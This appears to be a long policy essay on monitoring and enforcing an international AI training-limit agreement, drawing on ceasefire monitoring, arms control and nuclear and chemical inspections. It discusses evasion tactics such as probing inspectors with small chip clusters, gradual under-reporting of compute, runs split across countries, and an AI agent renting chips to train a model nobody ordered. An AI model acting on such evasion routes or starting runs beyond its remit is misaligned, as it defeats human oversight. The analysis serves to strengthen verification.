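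The United States and France brokered the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah in November 2024. The United States chaired the committee that oversaw the ceasefire, known as the Mechanism, and the other members were Israel, Lebanon, France and the United Nations (*By forcing normalisation on Beirut, Israel could turn Lebanon into another Ukraine*, The National, 2026). Hezbollah had no seat. The United States is Israel's closest ally and main arms supplier.

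The committee met in southern Lebanon, and the American embassy issued short statements afterwards. In one, quoted in Naharnet's *Ortagus in Mechanism meeting*, the embassy said the session was held to review the Lebanese army's progress in maintaining the ceasefire and advancing disarmament, both of which were Lebanese obligations. At another meeting, the Lebanese army presented a tally of Israeli violations on land and in the air. A Lebanese newspaper made the tally public, according to Naharnet's *What happened in the 'Mechanism' meeting?*

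One statement and one leak are not enough to show that the chair was biased. But a chair allied with one side can influence which violations the public hears about without saying anything false. The United Nations provided a partial check, because its secretary-general reports separately to the Security Council on the 2006 resolution behind the ceasefire (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

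In November 2025 Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the council's work, judged that the ceasefire was holding despite violations. Israel and Lebanon then added civilian representatives to the committee. But after meeting on 7 January 2026, the committee did not meet again that month, and L'Orient Today (2026) reported that two planned meetings had been postponed. By late February the civilians had been absent for weeks. According to Jadah (2026), in *Has the cease-fire 'mechanism' turned the page on civilian representation?*, Israel wanted only military members, to push Lebanon into direct negotiations. Naharnet's *Israel boycotts Mechanism meeting* cites a newspaper account that Israel also stayed away from a meeting entirely for the first time.

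In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Hezbollah attacked Israel and full-scale fighting resumed. Two rival arrangements followed in June. *Israel sidelined?* (Ben Ari, 2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan announced one of them, a "deconfliction cell" that Iran said it would help run, and that Israel was not listed as a member. *Doubts over US-Iran-Lebanon 'de-confliction' mechanism* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the cell's structure was still unclear in July.

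Days after that announcement, the United States, Israel and Lebanon signed a framework agreement of their own, which makes Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon depend on Hezbollah's disarmament. Hezbollah's leader called the agreement "null and void". In The Washington Institute's *Operationalizing the Trilateral Framework Agreement*, Matthew Levitt points out that the United States is both a party to the agreement and a monitor of compliance.

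The three governments have been looking for outside monitors ever since. By August, Israel and Lebanon had agreed on Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia as possible contributors to a force that would verify Hezbollah's disarmament, according to *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026). The UN peacekeepers' mandate expires at the end of 2026, and the head of UN peacekeeping has warned that this could leave nobody between the two armies (Kossaify, *Lebanese and Israeli forces could be left face-to-face*, 2026). One UN option would keep about 5,525 uniformed personnel to monitor the border area and investigate violations (Security Council Report, 2026). Washington is reportedly considering an observer force like the one in Egypt's Sinai desert (Naharnet, *US reportedly mulling Egypt-like monitoring team for Lebanon*,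 2026). Israeli strikes were continuing on 30 November (Arab News, *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut*, 2026).

A regional war did more to end the 2024 ceasefire than any weakness in its reporting. Still, the committee's reports depended on meetings, which depended on the members turning up. AI negotiators could avoid this flaw. Under the reference agreement, either the United States or China could suppress a report if publishing it needed the Executive Council's approval. The technical body could instead publish on fixed dates without that approval.

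### Whether monitoring reduces violations

Charap and colleagues reviewed the research on past ceasefires and found that third-party monitoring is consistently associated with longer peace. Monitoring increases the damage that cheating does to a government's reputation and helps to distinguish accidents from attacks. It also gives the injured side an alternative to shooting back, because a neutral party can confirm its complaint.

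The evidence that monitoring helps peace last is limited. The best-known study of ceasefires between states, by political scientist Page Fortna, covers only 48 cases. Governments that already want peace are more likely to accept monitors, so some of the apparent benefit may come from their intentions. A later study of 188 cases found that the overall strength of an agreement made no difference to how long peace lasted, although on-site verification and aerial surveillance did seem to help. Experts cited in the review also say that information from monitors often changes behaviour only when violations have political or economic consequences for the violator. In Ukraine, violations usually had no such consequences.

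Monitoring may cause some violations. Charap and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Aly Verjee in *Cooperation and Conflict* that explains how. One side may break the rules in front of monitors to send the other a message, to draw the monitors' attention to one place or type of weapon and away from another, or to test what they can detect or whether anyone will impose a penalty. Verjee offers this as theory and does not estimate how often it happens.

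The last two motives would be strong under an AI agreement. A government planning a large secret run would want to know whether inspectors can detect a small one. It could test them at little risk by linking 20 chips in a university building and waiting. The university could apologise for a technician's mistake if the inspectors noticed, and if they did not, the government would know that they had missed a cluster of that size. Detailed public reports would make such tests easier by showing what the inspectors saw and how quickly.

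### What to publish, and when

Inspectors would also have to handle many false alarms. In the earlier example of 830 monitored facilities, only nine of about 109 alarms a year were real. Publishing every alarm the next day, as the OSCE did with gunfire, would mean about a hundred false accusations a year. The OSCE could publish quickly because an explosion is usually easy to recognise, even when nobody knows who caused it, but a strange power reading may have an innocent explanation that takes a week to find.

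Secrecy also has drawbacks. American and Soviet officials discussed suspected arms-control violations in confidential commissions, which gave each side a chance to explain itself. But outsiders cannot put pressure on a violator they have not heard about, and confidential information leaks anyway, as it did in Lebanon. A confidential system also lets a government exaggerate in public without anyone being able to correct it.

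A reasonable compromise would be for inspectors to report each alarm privately and publish a summary every few months. They would tell the accused government and the other parties about an alarm within a day or so, possibly through something like the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026. The public summary would give the number of alarms, how many the inspectors had explained, how many remained open and where they had been refused access. It would leave out sensor locations and details of any model, which would protect commercial secrets and reveal less to a potential cheat about what the inspectors can see.

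The delay would have to be short. If a suspicious run could finish in twelve days, other governments would need to hear about it well before the next quarterly report.

### When operators report on themselves

Inspectors cannot watch everything, so most information about training runs would come from the companies. Each company would declare its runs to a national regulator, which would pass the figures to the international body. This is cheap and keeps trade secrets from foreigners, but it depends on the regulator being willing to challenge its own country's most important companies.

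A regulator under pressure may give way in small steps. Once it accepts a slightly low figure for one run, it finds it awkward to reject the next. Suppose a laboratory's first run uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP and each later run is 5 percent larger than the one before, but the laboratory reports 9 × 10^23 every time. After ten increases, a run uses about 1.47 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the Strict Threshold. No single step would look like a decision to break the agreement, and the government might not know that anyone had made one.

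China offers some evidence for this worry. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials gain from growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. The situation improved after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local authorities. A province with a successful AI laboratory would have similar reasons to protect it.

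China's civil nuclear industry is a counterexample. Its regulators are no more independent of the Party, but they have technical expertise, and IAEA inspectors check selected facilities. Competent staff and outside checks may therefore matter more than formal independence. This would be good news for an AI agreement, which can require inspections but cannot change China's political system.

American regulators have similar weaknesses. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. In 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system on the aircraft. Regulators' formal independence has also weakened. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for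 review. A regulator that answers to a president determined to beat China in AI might not look very hard for an overrun at a leading American laboratory.

American companies face lawsuits, a free press and hearings in Congress, which make it harder to hide a problem indefinitely. In Boeing's case, these checks had their main effect after the crashes. If an agreement is meant to prevent the training of a dangerous model, exposing a violation after the model has been trained would be too late.

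So neither government should rely solely on the other's regulator. The reference agreement already requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve the larger permitted runs. The inspectors could also choose a sample of declarations themselves and, with little notice, compare it with the original logs.

### Amnesty and whistleblowers

A laboratory that discovers its own mistake has to decide whether to report it. If it cares only about the penalty, it will report when

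penalty for reporting < chance of being caught × penalty if caught.

Suppose the penalty for a concealed overrun is a six-month ban on large runs, reduced to one month for violators who report promptly. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, a violator who stays silent faces an average ban of three months, so the reduced penalty would encourage honesty. With a 10 percent chance, the average is only about 18 days, and the same offer would fail. An amnesty therefore depends on good monitoring.

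In the United States, for example, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the aviation regulator may still formally find a violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

An amnesty in an AI agreement would also have to keep laboratories from benefiting from the violations they report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace gains nothing, but a laboratory that trains for too long gets a better model. Some laboratories would overrun on purpose if they could report it and keep the model. The amnesty could cancel the penalty but require the laboratory to delete the final model and go back to the last version saved below the limit.

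Deliberate concealment will more often come to light through employees. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers among their six layers of verification, and an engineer may know in the first week about a run that satellites would never reveal. But the employee's own government may treat the disclosure as a crime. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Moscow was developing a new class of nerve agents while it negotiated a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case only in 1994.

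Current American whistleblower protections would not solve this. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It does not cover reports to international inspectors, and an employee who told an inspector about a secret government cluster could be prosecuted for espionage.

Each party would have to legalize reporting suspected violations to the technical body, even when the information was classified. The reporting channel would also have to bypass the whistleblower's employer and national regulator, since either might be involved in the violation. Other countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would still need to check reports, because rivals and intelligence services could use the channel to plant false accusations.

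## Establishing who was responsible

A whistleblower or an alarm may reveal a forbidden training run without showing who was responsible. Investigators have to find out where the run happened, which organisation carried it out, whether a government ordered or tolerated it, and whether anyone meant to break the agreement. Chip records and network traffic help locate the run, while contracts, payments and login records help identify the organisation. Investigators usually have to infer the government's role from funding, orders and what officials did once they knew. An engineer's message about keeping a run out of the logs might be evidence of intent.

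Uncertainty about each answer compounds. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that a run took place at a certain site. If it did, they are 90 percent sure which company was behind it, and if they have the right company, they are 60 percent sure the government ordered the run. The chance that the whole accusation is correct is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 51 percent. They could still name the company with about 86 percent confidence.

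### When a company's act counts as the state's

The usual starting point is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them, and negotiators can replace them with special rules for a particular agreement. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that international law attributes to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. This definition does not include intent, though a treaty can make it matter.

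Anything a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's act, even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. State organs include ministries, courts and provincial governments. If an army laboratory secretly trained an AI model, that would be the state's act even if the general in charge had ignored orders from the capital.

A state is normally not responsible for a private company's acts unless the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and courts disagree about how much control is required. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and armed, because there was no proof that it had directed or enforced those abuses. By that standard, subsidies and a military contract would not be enough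 to make a state responsible for an AI company's forbidden training run.

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, under which it is enough for a state to help organise, coordinate or plan an armed group's operations. Zigane prefers this test for military AI, arguing in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026) that proving a state directed a particular act becomes extremely difficult as human control weakens and the software is opaque. But the ICJ rejected the test for state responsibility in 2007, and a government accused over a company's training run would cite that ruling.

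A state can also become responsible for a private act afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ found that the militants were not acting for Iran when they stormed the embassy, but that Iran had broken its separate duty to protect it. When Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and refused to end it, the continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state.

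A duty to prevent an event, like the duty to protect an embassy, is breached only when the forbidden event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. A government with careless regulators is therefore not in breach until somebody carries out a forbidden run. The government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to gaps in its own laws, but it could plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. A hardware fault during a run would probably not qualify, because the laboratory could have stopped the run.

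A series of small acts can amount to one larger breach only if the obligation defines them as wrongful when taken together. If an AI agreement prohibited a pattern of overruns, the other parties could treat a fifth overrun as completing a violation that began with the first. Without such a clause, they would have to argue each overrun as a separate minor violation.

### What the reference agreement requires of governments

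The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on duties to prevent violations. It requires each government to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in its jurisdiction, and not to permit any company there to exceed the training limits. Each government must also ensure that every cluster above the 16-chip limit is in a declared facility. If officials discover an illegal training run, they must halt it and report it to the technical body.

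These duties make legal responsibility much easier to establish. If a university technician links 20 chips together outside a declared facility, the government has failed to ensure that the cluster was in a declared one, and nobody has to prove that the government knew. A government might still argue that it took every reasonable step. The ICJ has treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to do what a state reasonably can, without a guarantee of success, and a lawyer could read "not permit" in the same way. "Ensure" is closer to a guarantee, while for small groups of chips outside declared facilities the draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. The negotiators should decide how strict each duty is, or governments will dispute the wording the first time a company breaks the rules.

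The draft leaves intent open except when AI development exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation. Such development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Read literally, this covers the laboratory whose repeated work took it four percent over the Strict Threshold, since its approval was for a smaller run. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what the developers wanted, but the assumption does not help them decide whether a government was behind the work. The draft also does not say how an accused party could rebut the assumption. The negotiators could limit it to concealed runs.

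### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its communist allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the alleged victims were Hmong villagers from Laos, whose men had fought in a secret army organised by the CIA. The villagers described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, recounts that the Carter administration first protested privately, in 1979, and published its evidence after the accused governments rejected the protests. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly voted for an investigation.

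The American government listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1982. It had refugee testimony, leaves with yellow spots, and reports from a University of Minnesota laboratory that had found trichothecenes, a family of toxins made by mould. An Army toxicologist had suggested testing for these toxins, partly because they matched the symptoms and partly because of classified intelligence about Soviet weapons research. The theory about which poison was used therefore already suggested Soviet involvement.

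*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how evidence undermined the American claim that yellow rain was a Soviet toxin weapon. In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen, as were all of the 100 or more samples that laboratories in several countries examined. American officials replied that the Soviets had added pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mix, which would be odd for a weapon made in a Soviet factory.

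Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, recognised the spots as bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm in Thailand cover at least an acre with hundreds of thousands of identical yellow spots. The bees flew too high for people on the ground to see easily. Villagers in eastern China had also mistaken bee droppings for poison from aircraft in 1976.

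The toxin results also proved unreliable. The US Army's own chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 samples, and a British laboratory found none in about 70. Neither could confirm the strongest result from Minnesota, where chemists had worked with much larger amounts of the same toxins and might have contaminated the samples. A later Army intelligence report listed positive results for 24 of 146 people used as controls. In monkeys, the main trace of the toxin became undetectable in blood within hours, but refugees had given their samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

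The early interviewers spoke only to people who said they had witnessed an attack, and their questionnaire assumed that one had happened. From late 1983, a joint team from the Defense and State Departments questioned some witnesses again. One man who had described attacks seen "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about them. Members of three neighbouring families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. In 1985 the team told Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. The government never published this finding, and it repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

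Meselson led the scientists who disputed the charge, so this is partly his own side of the dispute. The University of Chicago handout *Katz and Singer Yellow Rain* (2022) notes that the bee theory applied only to reports of yellow rain, and Tucker estimates that about 30 percent of refugee accounts described something else. Meselson and Robinson attribute those accounts to smoke, tear gas and ordinary explosives. They cannot rule out an isolated chemical attack, but the public evidence does not support Haig's charge against the Soviet Union.

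The Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, so American suspicion of Moscow was reasonable, but that suspicion probably made bad evidence from Laos look better than it was.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, sent a fact-finding mission to Syria. Its mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW panel to identify those responsible. Russia, Syria's main ally, voted in favour.

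The panel graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming, and named a culprit only when the evidence was at least sufficient. In its first nine cases it blamed Syrian government forces three times and Islamic State once, and left the other five unresolved. In October 2017 it held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed more than 80 people. Russia objected that the panel had not visited the town. It vetoed the panel's renewal three times, and the panel closed.

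Russia had no veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself, over Russian protests that this usurped the Security Council's role. A new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later and published its first report in April 2020. The team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin bombs near the town of Ltamenah on two days in March 2017, and a chlorine cylinder on the town's hospital on another day that month.

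Syria refused to cooperate, so the team worked largely from outside the country. It interviewed witnesses, studied bomb fragments and flight information, and compared impurities in the sarin with the chemistry of Syria's own stockpile. It also considered whether someone could have staged the attacks. The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is common in international fact-finding and lower than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The team inferred that attacks like these needed orders from senior commanders, but did not claim to have identified the chain of command. It left the member states to decide whether Syria had broken the treaty.

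In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organization. Russia and Syria continued to reject the findings, and they could point to documents leaked in 2019 showing that an OPCW engineer thought people had placed chlorine cylinders by hand at Douma, the site of a deadly attack in April 2018. The OPCW's investigation team re-examined this possibility with outside experts and concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

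These findings are much stronger than the yellow rain charges. The investigators did not work for an accusing government, they tested innocent explanations before publishing, and the OPCW's practice is to have more than one laboratory analyse a sample. But the Douma finding came almost five years after the attack. Much of that delay was political, since nobody had a mandate to assign blame at the time. Even after the team started work, its first report took about ten months. An AI laboratory could finish a forbidden training run and copy the model many times in that period.

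### The disclosure problem

Evidence persuades other governments only if they can examine it, and showing it can be risky. The country under inspection risks being spied on, as Daley describes. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that an adversary could exploit what it learns in a later war. An innocent government might have to open a military cluster's logs to clear its name, and it might prefer to remain under suspicion.

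The accusing government may also need to protect the way it discovered a violation. Suppose software that American intelligence planted in a laboratory's network reveals a hidden training run. If Washington publishes what it found, the laboratory will remove the software, but without that evidence other governments have only Washington's word. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, but did not publicly name the missile until 2017.

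Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma and propose an international organisation that can use intelligence without spreading it. Scher and colleagues mention a good example from February 1993, when the IAEA's board met in private to see American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The photographs convinced the board, which demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

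Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warn that sharing intelligence gives well-informed states extra influence, because those states choose which violations to report.

The reference agreement would make it hard to handle tips as the IAEA does. It promises to protect confidential information, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American tip about a Chinese laboratory would therefore go to the Chinese government. The obvious fix is to let the body withhold the source of a tip from the accused government, at least until inspectors have secured the site.

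Governments could also use intelligence to decide where to inspect, then base the accusation on what the inspectors find. A satellite image might lead inspectors to a warehouse, and any chips they found there would be the evidence. This method protects the source less well if only one spy could have known about the warehouse.

Daley suggests limiting what inspectors can learn. Monitoring channels would carry only the information needed to judge compliance, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected and kept. For sensitive tests of the monitoring system, he proposes a panel that has security clearances or that both sides trust. It would publish its conclusions and range of uncertainty but not its methods. A similar panel could review accusations. Neither idea would stop governments from drawing further conclusions from their own intelligence, and Daley says that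 whether such filtering would work against a determined state is conjecture.

### Shell companies, split runs and AI agents

A developer could exceed the Strict Threshold by running 1,000 H100s at half speed for 30 days, which would cost about $1.8 million at a rental price of, say, $2.50 an hour each. Plenty of small companies could afford that, so the cost doesn't indicate that a government is involved. If a shell company registered in one country rented the chips in a second country for an owner in a third, the second country would have to answer for the run under the reference agreement, because the run took place in its jurisdiction.

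To find the owner, investigators would trace the payments, the logins, the origin of the code and, most importantly, the finished model, because somebody presumably wants to use it. If another government ordered the run, both it and the host could be responsible, and an injured state could make a claim against each. Until the owner is known, the other parties should accuse the host only of failing to prevent the run.

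It is harder to establish who is responsible for a run spread over several countries. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, distinct from finding a hidden cluster. If the four sites in the earlier example of a split run were in different countries, each government could truthfully say that it had approved what looked like a legal run. A state that knowingly helps another break its obligations shares the responsibility, but these governments would not have known they were helping.

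Scher and colleagues anticipated something similar in their rules on research, which make each state stop its own part of a banned project. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The article on training should have an equivalent rule but doesn't. The technical body could still catch the organiser, because under the draft it sees the code for every approved run. If four countries submit closely related code for parts of the same model, somebody comparing the files should notice.

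When a laboratory defies its government, the government's response is the best evidence of its attitude. If officials cut the power, report the run and delete the model while inspectors watch, they probably did not want the run to happen. If the army starts using the model, the state has adopted the company's act, much as Iran adopted the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Fining the company but letting it keep the model is ambiguous, and other parties would reasonably suspect that the fine was for show. An agreement could remove the ambiguity by making supervised deletion the test of good faith.

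AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could start forbidden work that no person ordered. An agent told to improve a company's product might rent chips and begin training a new model. The reference agreement defines a training run as a computational process, so the run counts no matter who or what started it.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on agents that states deploy, proposes reading the International Law Commission's articles so that an agent's acts count as those of the state that deployed it, without making the agent a legal person. This seems right, because otherwise a government could escape responsibility by delegating to software. The paper leaves out agents that private companies deploy, but the duty to prevent would cover most of those cases, since the host government must stop forbidden runs no matter who starts them.

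Intent is harder to establish. Investigators would have to look at what people told the AI agent to do, which chips and funds they let it use, and whether they ignored warnings. If nobody has altered the agent's logs, detailed records could make this easier than reconstructing a conversation between two employees. But a manager who wants a forbidden run could set a target that only such a run would meet, and later blame the agent. The agreement could discourage this by requiring human approval before any agent starts a large job. A company that removed that safeguard would then be at fault even if nobody could prove that it intended the violation.

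### How sure to be before acting

A government that punishes the wrong state may break the law itself, because the International Law Commission's articles allow countermeasures only against a state that is actually responsible. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on levels of confidence. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Confidence | Typical evidence | What it could justify |
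|---|---|---|
| Possible (below 50%) | One alarm or an unchecked tip | A private question and a request to preserve the logs |
| Probable (50–80%) | Two independent kinds of evidence | An inspection, closer monitoring and a temporary pause in the suspected run |
| Well supported (80–95%) | Evidence that outside experts have reviewed, after testing innocent explanations | A formal finding, public blame and reversible penalties |
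| Almost certain (above 95%) | Original records, physical evidence or a confession | Lasting penalties, such as the surrender of chips |

The Syria team's "reasonable grounds" standard has no official percentage, but the team's reports would probably belong in the third row. The parties should grade each part of an accusation separately. They might be almost certain that a company carried out a forbidden run but think it only possible that the government approved it. That would justify deleting the model and penalising the company. The government would face questions about its role and a claim that it had failed in its duty to prevent the run.

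The reference agreement has no such scale. It lets a party take "protective actions" against a suspected superintelligence project, including military strikes as a last resort, on "credible evidence". It does not define that phrase or require the Executive Council's review to happen before a strike. An accuser may believe weak evidence is credible, as Haig presumably did about yellow rain. A safer rule would require the accuser to show its evidence to a panel with security clearance before acting, unless the suspected run would finish before the panel could meet.

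## Clarifying an ambiguous case and ruling on it

Before governments respond to a suspected breach, they need to ask the accused government for an explanation, check it, and decide whether a breach took place. The United States and the Soviet Union asked for and checked explanations in a private commission. Nuclear inspectors report to a board that can vote on a finding, and the treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of another member. Each arrangement has a long record, and the reference agreement borrows from the nuclear and chemical arrangements.

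### A private commission for doubtful cases

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement stopped both sides from building more land-based launchers for such missiles. The two countries set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about compliance. One commissioner from each country, each with a team of advisers, met in Geneva at least twice a year. Neither country could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

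The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, defended this secrecy at a closed hearing, published soon afterwards as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said that secrecy let the two sides speak candidly, and that the administration told the relevant committees of Congress about any understanding the commission reached. A State Department paper printed with the hearing lists eight questions the Americans had raised and six the Soviets had raised.

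One case concerned new Soviet silos that the Americans noticed in 1973. If the silos were for missiles, they violated the Interim Agreement. The Soviets replied that they were launch-control centres. American intelligence gradually reached the same conclusion, and the United States closed the case in early 1977, more than three years after it began.

American crews working on Minuteman missile silos had begun covering them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, several times larger than the ones they had used before. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites. The United States insisted that they only kept the weather out, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. It never admitted a breach, and nobody had to rule on whether there had been one.

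The case closest to a late AI declaration came in 1976. The Soviets had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room under the limits for new missile submarines, and they missed the deadline for 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans raised it and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until then, and they kept both promises. An AI agreement could treat a late declaration the same way, by requiring the laboratory to delay its next large run until its paperwork was complete.

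The commission could not settle a question that the treaty had left open. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When the Soviets deployed the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, the Americans could protest but not show a violation. The negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, had to write the definition. The disputed research on medical scans would raise a similar problem. Under the reference agreement, the technical body's research division could interpret the boundary without waiting for a new treaty, although either Council member could veto its interpretation.

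American officials also checked their suspicions before raising them. In 1975 they investigated whether Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites, and concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines were the cause. They did not take the matter to the commission, but newspapers later reported it as a Soviet violation.

The State Department wrote its paper while President Carter was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to make the commission look successful. But the Soviets could easily check some of the results by satellite, such as whether the shelters were gone.

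### Public accusations in the 1980s

The commission's privacy was never complete. American newspapers speculated about Soviet cheating before a special session in early 1975, and the Soviet Union objected when the United States published a paper on compliance in 1978. Under President Reagan, public accusation became official policy, and from January 1984 his administration sent Congress a series of reports on Soviet violations. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the administration heavily downplayed the commission during Reagan's first term, and allegations in the press made useful discussion there even harder.

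The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, contains six findings under the ABM Treaty. Officials called one activity a violation and another a probable violation, and they described the evidence on others as ambiguous or insufficient. But in all six findings they warned that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory, so even the cases they could not decide counted against Moscow.

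The clear violation was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outward, and this one was far inland. A British minister told Parliament that Washington had raised the radar with Moscow several times without getting a satisfactory answer (Hansard, 1986). In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons, mainly because of Soviet violations. The commission held a special session that July at Moscow's request but settled nothing. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

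Duffy and Loukiantzev judge that the commission resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile. Publicity probably made its work harder, but that effect is hard to separate from the hostility of the period or from the fact that one of the accusations was true. A commission of two equals can clear up a misunderstanding or arrange a quiet correction, but it cannot rule against a side that has cheated and will not stop.

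### South Korea and Iran

The IAEA's board of governors, made up of 35 member governments, can rule by majority vote that a country is in non-compliance, and no member has a veto. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council but does not define the term.

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that some of its scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The scientists had made only about 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77 percent. Inspectors also confirmed that South Korean researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 without declaring it. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the failure to report this work a matter of serious concern.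 That November the board agreed, but it did not find South Korea in non-compliance. It noted that the quantities were small, that there was no sign the experiments had continued and that the country was cooperating.

Iran's case began in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 inspectors had established that Iran had hidden parts of its programme for 18 years, including imported uranium and tests of enrichment centrifuges. The board criticised Iran but did not find it non-compliant, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of its enrichment work. Iran restarted part of the programme in August 2005. The next month the board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's breaches amounted to non-compliance. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report the case to the Security Council.

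Critics called this political, because both countries had enriched uranium in secret and the board had spared South Korea, an American ally. Most of the evidence against Iran was also two years old by the time of the ruling, and the change since then was that the talks were failing. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections department until 2005, later argued that the board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too.

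The board's defenders reply that the two cases were very different in scale. South Korea disclosed a few laboratory experiments that had ended, whereas Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant and had repeatedly changed its story. The delay was also useful because it gave Iran a reason to keep its enrichment work suspended.

These are good reasons for treating the two countries differently, but South Korea had still plainly broken its duty to declare nuclear material. The board's difficulty was that a finding of non-compliance would have sent an embarrassed but cooperative government to the Security Council over a fifth of a gram of uranium. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by allowing a finding of minor breach that has no automatic consequences. Inspectors could then record every overrun honestly, including those by friendly countries, and leave punishment for later.

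Governments will still consider what others might do with a finding. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Israel had probably made its plans well before the vote, but a government that fears a war will hesitate to vote for a finding that another government could use to justify one. The problem would be worse under the reference agreement, whose Council can follow a finding by recommending protective actions, including military strikes.

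### The inspection that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the team enters, but it must provide access within 108 hours after the team arrives in the country.

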